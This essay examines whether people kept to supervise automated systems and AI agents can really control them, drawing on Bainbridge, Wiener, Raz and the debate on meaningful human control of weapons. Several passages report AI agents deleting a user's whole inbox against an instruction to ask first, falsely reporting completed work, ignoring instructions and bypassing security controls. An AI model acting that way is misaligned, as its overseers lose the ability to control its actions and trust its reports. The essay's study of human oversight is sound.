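# The babysitter worry: can humans control the systems that replace them?

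## Where the babysitter worry comes from

In 2012 Missy Cummings, then an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, explained why military drone operators get bored. Automated systems keep the aircraft running, and the operator, often an experienced fighter pilot, spends most of a shift of up to twelve hours watching and waiting. She said in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* that boredom is a much bigger problem "in any system where a human is effectively babysitting the automation".

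People often compare supervising automated systems to babysitting. "The babysitter worry" is a label for the argument that automation leaves people supervising replacements they cannot control. The supervisor's title reassures everyone else, but very little the supervisor does affects how the machine behaves. The label does not refer to a legal doctrine or a school of thought.

### Loops and supervisors

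Suppose a caseworker in a welfare office has spent twenty years deciding applications for housing benefit. She reads the file, checks the income figures, sometimes phones the claimant, and grants or refuses the application. Then the office buys software that makes the decisions, and keeps her on to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. The office has automated her task, meaning that a machine now does it, and she has become a supervisor. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which the machine does the task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes.

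People usually describe her involvement in each decision in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts, and takes in the result. She is a human in the loop if no letter goes out until she clicks "approve". She is a human on the loop if the letters go out automatically while she watches a screen and can press a button to stop them. She is out of the loop if nobody watches and she learns of a bad refusal only when the claimant complains.

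Human oversight is a loose term for everything she might do, including monitoring, checking, correcting and stopping. This looseness is a problem because the office can truthfully claim to have human oversight whether she studies every file or clicks through four hundred in a morning. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth makes a similar complaint about "human in the loop", which he regards as a catch-all that reassures people and lets them get on with the technical discussion.

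The newest term is "AI agent", which means an AI system that carries out many steps and uses software tools with little human direction. An agent in the welfare office might open the file, query the tax records, write to the landlord, draft the decision and send it. The caseworker might see a one-paragraph summary at the end.

### Too fast to interrupt

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave an early version of the worry in a lecture in December 1959. In the printed text, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that they can therefore always interfere with it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its record of past games. After ten to twenty hours,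 it could beat the man who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build. But he argued that a machine works far faster than a person over a limited range of tasks, so its makers may work out what it did only after it has finished, when criticism is of no use.

He also saw that an off switch is not enough, because the person holding it must also know in time that the machine needs to be stopped. Wiener compared the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are.

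Whether a machine is too fast depends on how long people take to notice its mistakes. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The welfare office is more like the bottle factory than a runaway car. The caseworker has time to examine any single refusal, but thousands may go out before anyone sees that they share a mistake. Wiener advised that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

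A small incident in February 2026 followed a similar pattern. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent sorting her email. It behaved well on a test inbox for weeks, but on her real inbox it lost her instruction to ask before acting and began deleting everything. Fortune (2026) reported that she had to run to the computer in her home to stop it, and that it deleted the whole inbox. This is one person's account of one mishap, but it is useful because Yue had the expertise and knew what was going wrong, yet had too little time.

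Engineers of the 1970s came at the subject from the other side, with machines that needed a person only now and then. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator at MIT could by then teach such an arm to take a nut off a bolt, press a button, and watch it work with a stop button at hand. The 1978 report is the source of a famous scale with ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated in shorter form. Four of the levels are enough to place the caseworker:

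- At level 1 the computer gives no help, and she decides every claim herself.
- At level 5 the computer suggests a decision and carries it out if she approves. She is in the loop.
- At level 6 she has a limited time to veto the decision before the computer carries it out anyway, which puts her on the loop.
- At level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to her.

The scale is good at recording who has the formal last word, but it does not record whether that person is in a position to use it. A caseworker at level 5 who approves every suggestion unread produces exactly the decisions that level 10 would produce, yet an organisation chart would show her in charge of all of them. The babysitter worry comes from this difference between having formal authority and being able to use it.

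### The operator who stays behind

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based an argument on the gap in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define her term a little more sharply, as a solution that makes a problem bigger.

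Bainbridge's argument begins with the designer, who may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove him. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in the running plant. Designers also can't automate everything, so the operator still has to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge called what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks", since nobody chose them to suit a human.

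The operator is left with two jobs. He must monitor the automatic system, and when it fails he must take over or call someone who can.

Bainbridge first considered what happens when an operator has to take over from an automatic system. Something is already wrong with the process, so the situation calls for unusual actions and the operator needs to be more skilled than average. But he has been watching a machine do the work, and skill fades without practice, though how much it fades is an empirical question. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An operator who must take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and has to act on the minimum of information.

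She thought monitoring was the worse task, though it looks easier. People cannot keep paying attention to a display where almost nothing happens, so the designer adds an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is not working. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge then described "a more serious irony". The plant's owners installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and now they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer can follow fully specified rules faster than he can, and weigh more factors at once, he cannot check its decisions as they happen. He can only judge from a distance whether they seem acceptable. If the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions,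 human judgement is also a poor test of which ones to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

She thought operators were aware of all this. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She wrote that for an operator without the skill to take over, the job is one of the worst there is, because it is very boring but carries great responsibility. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person, who will get almost no practice on the job.

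The paper is five pages long and reports no experiments by Bainbridge. She reasons from other people's laboratory studies and her own knowledge of industrial plants, and her argument applies to some other kinds of work better than others. Much of the section on taking over depends on a physical process that can't be put on hold, whereas a benefit claim can wait, and the caseworker can spend an hour on a hard file if her managers allow it. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when nobody was rushing them.

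The point about standards applies much better here. If the office bought its software because caseworkers were slow and inconsistent, a caseworker who disagrees with its result faces the awkward question of whether to trust her own judgement instead. In some cases she has good reason to, because she may have information the software lacks, for example that the claimant's payslip belongs to a brother with the same initials. But if she has no extra information and is less reliable than the software on the same file, Bainbridge's dilemma applies in full.

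### The babysitter returns

Cummings expected the problem to be much bigger in five to ten years because there would be much more automation. Some office jobs have since come to resemble the drone operator's. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in fields that include healthcare, finance and manufacturing, found that wherever employers brought in generative AI, professional and technical workers moved from carrying out a process to supervising it. Some of these jobs consisted of tedious review of the software's output, while others called for skilled interpretation and troubleshooting.

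The word has also come back, mostly among programmers, who were early to hand whole tasks to agents. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They open by paraphrasing a user who babysits most of what an agent does because it strays so often that the job takes several times longer than doing it by hand.

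Mittal and colleagues used a language model to help identify 4,367 posts describing failures in how an agent carried out delegated work. They excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task. The most common complaint was that agents kept running without making progress (15 per cent of the failures), followed by agents ignoring an explicit instruction (13 per cent). About one in ten failures was a false report of completed work. In one case, the agent told its user that it had updated fifteen files, but it had not changed one of them.

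None of this gives a failure rate, because people post about what annoys them and the classifier missed roughly a third of what human readers found in a test sample. The follow-up survey of 73 heavy users of agents, in July and August 2026, is more telling for the babysitter worry. Each person read short scenarios of five out of 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds, the failures that users rated more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included getting around a security control and taking a drastic step without asking.

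These are opinions about written scenarios, with only 14 to 17 people rating each kind, and they do not measure what anyone caught. They are still a reason to be careful with the survey's other numbers. Thirteen of 16 raters had met an agent that flattered them, while five of 17 had met one that bypassed a security control. Bypasses may be rarer, but they may also be underreported, because they are easier to miss than flattery, which appears on the screen.

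People use the word "babysitter" to make two different complaints. One is that babysitting is tedious because the machine is poor. Meiklejohn (2026) gives an example in *Babysitting the Agent*. He was building a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent, and each time the agent reported that a piece of work was finished, he opened the app, clicked around and found the part that did not work. "I feel like a goddamn babysitter," he wrote. His frustration is justified, but he is in control because he knows what the app should do and finds the faults.

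The other complaint is that babysitting is empty work because the machine is usually right. Suppose the welfare office's software gets 199 claims in 200 right. The caseworker approves claims all day, and most days every approval is correct. Nothing in her work prepares her for a claim the software gets wrong or helps her recognize it. This is the babysitter worry proper, though the comparison fits rather badly, since a real babysitter knows more than the child and can carry the child out of the room.

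A better machine fixes the first complaint but makes the second worse, so it matters which one someone is making. There are signs that the first is already changing. Among the failures in Mittal and colleagues' posts, the share involving agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent over the eighteen months, although the share involving wasted time and money, or work abandoned too early, rose.

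Hallsworth similarly distinguishes the strain of having too much to check from the slackness of having too little to do, and he points out that the same person can experience both on the same day. Current agents make that quite likely, because they produce enough visible faults to keep a supervisor busy while, if the users in the survey are right, most of the serious faults are not among the visible ones.

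## The argument, premise by premise

Behind the complaint that babysitting is empty work lies an argument in seven steps:

1. An organisation replaces people with a system because the system does the task better, faster or more cheaply.
2. The organisation keeps a person to supervise the system.
3. To control the system, that person needs attention, understanding and skill, and the power to intervene.
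4. Replacement erodes each of these.
5. So the supervisor may hold the office without the control.
6. Law and institutions attach authority and blame to the office.
7. So they may certify control that does not exist.

Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions, and the other five are premises.

Premise 1 combines three motives that cause different problems. If the welfare office bought its software to save money, the caseworker may still be the better judge of a claim, but she now has four hundred of them. If the office bought it because it decides claims better than she does, she faces Bainbridge's problem of having to check a machine whose judgement is better than her own. If the office wanted speed, she may be too late to intervene, however good her judgement is. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, makes the point about weapons. Armed forces want AI partly because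 it acts faster than people and finds patterns they cannot recognise, but these advantages also make it hard to see how a person could oversee it.

Premise 3 is about what control is, which philosophers and engineers dispute. As stated, it makes every requirement necessary, so a person who lacks any one of them lacks control. An alert, expert caseworker has no control if her manager reverses every override, nor does a caseworker who has a stop button but can't tell what she is looking at.

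Premise 4 is empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it. The usual evidence for it concerns people who are bored or out of practice, but Davidovic describes how operators can lose control without being either. Developers test a weapon system with its operators in place. When people and machine together do badly, the developers often change the screen or the training until the operators accept the right answer. She imagines operators who distrust a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers take the misleading object off the display, and the operators start to agree with the system, correctly. The results improve, as intended, but the operators now agree because the developers arranged the screen so that they would. This is a thought experiment, but a welfare office could plausibly do the same by removing claimants'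 letters from the screen because sad letters lead to bad overrides.

Premise 6 concerns how other people use the caseworker's title. When a court asks who approved the refusal, or a regulator asks whether the office has human oversight, the office can answer by naming her. The harm in step 7 is therefore additional to the software's own mistakes. An office that knew nobody was in control might test the software harder, or use it on fewer claims. Davidovic worries that people who overstate what human control can do will neglect other solutions.

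### Impossible, or only not secured

The argument has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, once a system has replaced people because it outperforms them, nobody can control it by supervising it. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is a claim of this kind. In the weak version, appointing a supervisor is not enough to secure control, so the organisation has to do something more, and it may not succeed.

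To refute the strong version, we need only one case in which a supervisor is worse at the task than the machine but still, in ordinary working conditions, catches most of its serious mistakes in time to stop them. Such cases are easy to imagine, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Hardly anyone can find the two prime factors of a long number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them and see whether the product is right. A caseworker who can't match the software on a complicated income history may still notice that it has counted the rent twice. So the strong version is false as a general claim about supervision, but it remains plausible for tasks where checking means doing the work again, or where there is no time to check.

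To refute the weak version, a critic would have to show that people appointed to the role, with the training and caseload that employers ordinarily give them, normally correct errors often enough to deserve the trust that others place in them. One excellent control room wouldn't refute it, because its owners may have spent years on training and staffing, which defenders of the weak version say is necessary.

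The weak version has a different problem, because it can become trivial. Nobody thinks a job title alone gives someone control, and a single idle supervisor would prove the point. The claim is worth arguing about only if supervisors often lack control where courts, managers or the public assume they have it, which is an empirical question.

### Why not always defer?

Even if the caseworker is attentive, well trained and free to override the software, she still has to decide whose judgement to follow when they disagree, and there is a respectable argument that she should never follow her own.

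It comes from the philosophy of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006) asks, as he had for decades, how a person could ever be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) describes his answer as the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. Its central condition, the "normal justification thesis", is that an authority is legitimate only if people conform better to the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

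Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well will probably do better by obeying the board than by working out marina policy herself. Raz adds that the board's rule pre-empts her own reasons about water toys, much as a court's verdict replaces the parties' arguments. She doesn't weigh the rule alongside those reasons, because the board has, ideally, already weighed them.

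The caseworker has reason to pay people who are entitled to benefit and refuse people who aren't. If the software is right more often than she is on every kind of claim, she does this better by following it. She also shouldn't weigh its answer against the rest of the file and then decide for herself, because her own judgement is less reliable. A rational supervisor would therefore always defer, so even if she weren't complacent, her supervision would make no difference to any decision.

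Raz's theory has other conditions. One of them, the independence condition, says that the matter must be one where it is better to get things right than to decide for oneself. It protects choices such as whom to marry, where deciding is part of what makes the life one's own. It does not help the caseworker, because she is deciding about other people's rent and her autonomy does not entitle her to get that wrong.

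The dependence thesis looks more promising. As Kirby explains it, an authority's commands must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. Raz also thought that authorities impose duties by expressing an intention to do so. Software that predicts outcomes from past files doesn't obviously attempt to weigh anything, and it has no intention to bind anyone. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A benefits program seems to have theoretical authority at most. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, calls such programs "Automatic Authorities", but he means automated systems used to exercise power over people, which doesn't imply a right to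 that power. Himma raises a more general objection in the title of a paper, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*.

All this may be correct, but it helps the caseworker very little. A thermometer has no authority over a nurse, but a nurse who feels a forehead and disagrees with a working thermometer should usually believe the thermometer. Raz compared following an authority with taking advice or being guided by "technical devices". If the software is only a source of evidence, the caseworker may weigh it against other evidence, which is better than having to obey it. But if it is much more reliable than she is, she will nearly always agree with it.

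A better reply disputes the word "always". In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley argues that Raz's theory fails to support full deference even to the state. A habit of obeying automatically unless something seems badly wrong is likely to produce better results than a rule of setting one's own reasons aside. Quigley is writing about citizens and the law, but the caseworker could likewise approve by habit and stop when a file looks odd.

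She also needs a way to know that the software deserves her deference. Raz wrote in the same article that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that their subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether they are legitimate. Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that point the other way, and Placani doubts that people can meet the condition, partly because they may only be assuming that the authority they follow is legitimate. The caseworker may know that the software scored well on last year's claims, but not whether the score still holds after a change in the rules, or for a claimant paid in three currencies. Judging that is a substantial job, separate from approving files one by one, and someone can be good at it without being better than the software at deciding claims.

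The last objection is that some decisions matter partly because a person makes them. Raz's test works best where there is a right answer and the only question is who will find it more often. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz cannot explain why a democratic decision might bind people regardless of how good its results are. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers AI that replaces judges outright instead of assisting them, because this case shows more clearly which values are at stake. A claimant might reasonably want a refusal to come from someone who could have said yes. This is a reason for having a human decide, though, and a caseworker who defers to the software every time only appears to decide. The law recognises other reasons for keeping a person involved that are unrelated to control.

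### When an override helps

Quigley's habit with exceptions works only if the caseworker makes the right exceptions. We can calculate how selective she has to be. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Each claim has two possible answers, grant or refuse, and wrongly granting a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one. The software is right with probability a, and the caseworker, working alone, is right with probability b. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about a claim when the software is wrong about it.

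The two disagree when exactly one of them is right. The software is right and she is wrong with probability a(1−b), and the reverse happens with probability (1−a)b. Suppose the software's accuracy, a, is 0.95 and hers, b, is 0.80. Out of 1,000 claims, the software gets 50 wrong, and she gets 40 of those right. She also gets 190 wrong out of the 950 that the software gets right. They therefore disagree on 230 claims, and she is right on 40 of them.

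If she overrides at every disagreement, every decision is simply hers, and accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 80. To improve on the software she has to choose. Let h be the share of disagreements with the machine wrong that she overrides, and f the share with the machine right. Accuracy is then

a + h(1−a)b − f·a(1−b),

which is higher than a only if

h/f > a(1−b) / ((1−a)b).

The right-hand side is the odds that the software is right when the two disagree. With these numbers it is 190 to 40, or 4.75, so she has to be almost five times as likely to override when the software is wrong as when it is right. If the software improves to 99 per cent and she stays at 80, the threshold rises to 24.75.

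Suppose she is a fairly discerning supervisor. When she disagrees with the software, she overrides it 60 per cent of the time if it is wrong and 10 per cent of the time if it is right, so her ratio is 6.

| Correct decisions in 1,000 claims | Software 95% accurate | Software 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| She never overrides | 950 | 990 |
| She overrides at every disagreement | 800 | 800 |
| She overrides selectively (h = 0.6, f = 0.1) | 955 | 975 |
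| Ratio h/f needed to do any good | 4.75 | 24.75 |

With no change in her ability to spot errors, the woman increases the number of correct decisions by five when she checks the weaker software and reduces it by fifteen when she checks the stronger. She also has less to learn from with the stronger software, because it makes only eight mistakes in 1,000 claims that she can catch, and these are mixed in with 198 false alarms of her own.

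The assumption that both errors do equal harm is unrealistic, and dropping it can change the answer. Suppose that wrongly refusing a family its housing benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying it, and that the accuracy figures are the same for grants and refusals. When the caseworker overturns a refusal, she risks a wrongful payment to prevent a wrongful refusal, so the threshold falls to a tenth of its value in the table. For the 99 per cent software it becomes about 2.5, which she easily meets. For the 95 per cent software it drops below 1, and overturning every refusal she disagrees with is better than overturning none. When she overturns a grant, she risks the more harmful error, so the thresholds are ten times those in the table. An office that accepted these numbers would let her overturn refusals freely but grants only rarely.

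Extra information also gives her a good reason to override the software in some disagreements and not others. Among the 1,000 claims there might be 20 where she knows something that the software doesn't, such as whose payslip is in the file. If she can tell which 20 they are, she can override the software only on those. If it gets half of them wrong and she gets them all right, the number of correct decisions rises from 950 to 960, even though her general accuracy is still 80 per cent.

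Assuming independence probably overstates her ability to catch errors, because people and software may both get the same difficult files wrong. If both are wrong on 30 claims in 1,000 instead of the 10 that independence implies, she can catch only 20 of the weaker software's mistakes while raising 170 false alarms, and the threshold rises from 4.75 to 8.5. She may also see the software's answer before forming her own, so that her judgement is not independent of it. Only experiments and case records can establish h and f for real supervisors.

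### Rule by algorithm

A supervisor might pass the test in the table and still leave the public with a grievance if nobody can tell the claimant why she lost. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) treats this as a question of political legitimacy, which coercive public decisions need if officials are to impose them rightfully. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people in the system can do. He intends the word to be neutral. An algocracy can still have people in or on the loop, so the word doesn't imply that computers have seized power.

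Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If some people know better than the rest which outcomes are right, and outcomes make decisions legitimate, it seems those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because he thinks citizens must be able to accept the reasons behind the decisions that bind them. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in public decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, and therefore threatens legitimacy.

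Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item on whatever shelf has room. Workers understand the software's purpose but can't find anything without its directions. Danaher thinks that knowing the general purpose may be enough in a warehouse but not in a tax audit or a trial. In those cases, people must be able to examine the factors that produced the result, though not every line of code.

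Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms, because they may collect more tax and, with care, may be less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep people involved, and the first is human review. European law already had a version of this when he wrote. Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Danaher gives two reasons why review falls short. The reviewer may be unable to follow the system. If she can, it is because she is an expert, and the public then depends on experts it cannot check, which is Estlund's problem again.

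Giving every citizen an algorithm of their own doesn't satisfy Danaher either. He cites chess teams that pair a person with a computer, in which top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too much. The evidence is from 2013 or earlier and concerns a game, but it is another form of the override threshold, since an expert's confidence does more harm as the machine gets better. Danaher puts some hope in combining a right of review with technologies that enhance human understanding, but he is not optimistic about getting them in time.

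Danaher's worry overlaps with the babysitter worry, but his is about citizens who cannot understand a decision, while the babysitter argument is about a supervisor who has no power to affect it. Making the program perfectly transparent would answer much of his complaint, but the caseworker supervising it would be just as bored as before.

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, replies that Danaher's first premise is too strong. A lack of understanding gives some reason to think a decision less legitimate, but other things can outweigh it. He imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases with the ordinary human faults and consults a sage who never explains herself. Auditors find that the queen does better with the sage's advice than alone, and that the sage would do better still without the queen. So the queen decides to yield whenever they disagree, and her accuracy rises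 to the sage's. Chomanski thinks we should accept this, and by analogy accept officials who yield to reliable software. He is right about accuracy, as the first row of the table shows. But the arrangement he defends is exactly the empty office, because Oona keeps the final say in every case and it no longer changes any outcome.

He also doubts that there is much transparency to lose. He cites a 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer, who found that the reasons judges give for sentences are not a reliable guide to what influenced them. In one of the studies they reviewed, judges setting bail listed a complex set of considerations but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares real software with ideal judges. But it gives less reason to trust judges to supervise software, since the judges in the bail study seem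 to have deferred to a human adviser.

Chomanski gives understanding some value. He compares algorithms that citizens could understand in principle, after expensive training, to a public consultation at a place they can reach only by helicopter. *Beyond transparency* makes a related criticism of two popular remedies, disclosing how a system works and telling people what change would have altered their result. It argues that both promise to empower individuals but leave them problematically dependent on others. Chomanski's own answer is that most voters know little about how government decides anything, with or without algorithms, so outcomes should count for a great deal. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2024) is a useful warning here, because it criticises theorists who confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. The sage's better record shows that her verdicts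 are more often correct, but it doesn't establish who entitled her to give them.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. Since algorithms don't seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense, he concludes that the standards we use for human rulers apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments. But if a welfare office keeps a caseworker to approve the software's decisions, a human is again the decision-maker, at least on paper. She does owe the claimant reasons, and she may have none to give except that the software rejected the claim.

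## What counts as meaningful human control

Premise 3 lists what a supervisor needs in order to control a system: attention, understanding, skill and the power to intervene. Since about 2013, diplomats, engineers and philosophers have argued over what belongs on such a list, mostly under the heading of "meaningful human control". The phrase means, roughly, control substantial enough that a system's behaviour answers to human reasons and that we can attribute it to a responsible person. Beyond that the definitions differ a good deal, and three imaginary people help to compare them:

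- The button-presser sits at a weapon's console and presses "fire" whenever a light turns on.
- The uninformed supervisor watches a weapon that fires by itself. She is alert and has a working stop button, but her screen tells her nothing about what the weapon is aiming at.
- The absent designer set strict limits on where, when and at what a weapon may fire, and then went home.

### From a weapons campaign to the United Nations

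The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. The British government had just assured Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a human, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and thought this would be legal if the system could apply the laws of war. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" without a qualifier such as "meaningful" excludes very little.

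Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, which it said required at least three things. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, why the system has suggested a target, and the likely effects. A human must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

The button-presser acts without information. Article 36 (2015) later addressed this kind of case, writing that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. The uninformed supervisor also lacks information, and the weapon fires without any action from her. Article 36 thought that setting parameters, as the absent designer does, was clearly not enough either, but its case against him is less firm. Navies already had ship-mounted guns that shot down missiles automatically,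 and defenders argued that these guns were lawful because the operator understood the sensor and decided where and for how long it ran. Article 36 did not reject this argument outright, but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight such limits had to be.

Many states accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons: the phrase leaves room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training can understand it, and it lets diplomats avoid defining autonomy. But it soon lost part of its meaning. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over attacks, over a weapon's critical functions,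 or over weapon systems in general. A government could control a weapon system by testing it and deciding when to launch it, without controlling any of the attacks the weapon then makes.

The United States uses a different phrase. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, and have no influence afterwards, whereas "control" suggests lasting influence. "Appropriate" also lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation, while Article 36 wanted a minimum for every attack. Liu and Xu report in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the United States criticises "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The criticism is fair, but "appropriate"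 is no more exact. The absent designer could pass the American test if a commander judged his limits suitable for the mission. The other two cannot judge a target themselves, but the wording leaves room to argue that a commander has already exercised enough judgment.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus, but there is still no treaty specifically about these weapons. The parties' Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.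 Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

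### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account borrows from the debate about free will. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how people can be responsible for what they do if everything they do has a cause. They answered that a person can be responsible without escaping causes, but she needs what they called guidance control, which depends on the process that leads to her action.

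That process must first be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a fairly wide range of circumstances, the person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would then do so. An agoraphobic fails this condition if he knows he should go out and help someone in the street but can't make himself leave the house. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that she sees, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. A brainwashed person fails this second condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

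The button-presser fails the first condition because he would press the button whenever the light came on, whatever was in the target area. The absent designer may meet both conditions if he thought carefully about his limits and accepts that he will have to answer for them. The uninformed supervisor is harder to place. She decides soundly and would stop the weapon if she knew of a reason to, but she never learns of the reasons. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about one person's own actions, so their theory doesn't obviously account for a defect in the screen she relies on.

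Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) widened the theory by treating the machine, the interface and the people as a single decision-making process. It replaced Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions with tracking and tracing, which apply to that whole process.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. For example, a system tracks whether children are present at a target if it would register children when, and only when, they were there. It must also behave as the humans' reasons require, for example by holding fire when children are present.

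These conditions concern what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record doesn't prove that it meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Benefits software could similarly refuse late applications because lateness went with ineligibility in the past files. Its results might look excellent until a postal strike delayed everyone's applications.

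Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they meet both conditions, but no single person does, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

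In the three cases, whether the two conditions are met depends surprisingly little on the supervisor. Suppose the light turns on only when a well-tested system has identified an enemy missile over open sea, and the officer who installed the system understands both how it works and her own responsibility for it. The weapon may then be under meaningful human control, but the man who presses the button contributes nothing to that control, because a wire could do his job. The uninformed supervisor's weapon may also be under someone's control, but not hers. The absent designer can satisfy both conditions if he understood what he was building and the limits he set keep the weapon to situations it can handle.

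This matters for the babysitter worry because someone else may have control even if the supervisor doesn't. The software's designers, or the officials who wrote the benefit rules, may control the decisions well. The office is still wrong to name the caseworker as the person in control, and its mistake may keep everyone from asking whether the designers did their part.

The account has since spread beyond weapons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies it to cars. It explains that engineers usually think of control as a causal, operational relation, whereas tracking concerns whether a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study based on interviews with physicians, uses the two conditions to discuss software that advises on treatment.

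### Whose reasons, and are there enough of them?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons a system must track, except that they must be human. The odd result is that a commander who knows a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack for exactly that reason, has it under meaningful human control. They accept this because control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Having control also makes the commander clearly culpable, as most people would want.

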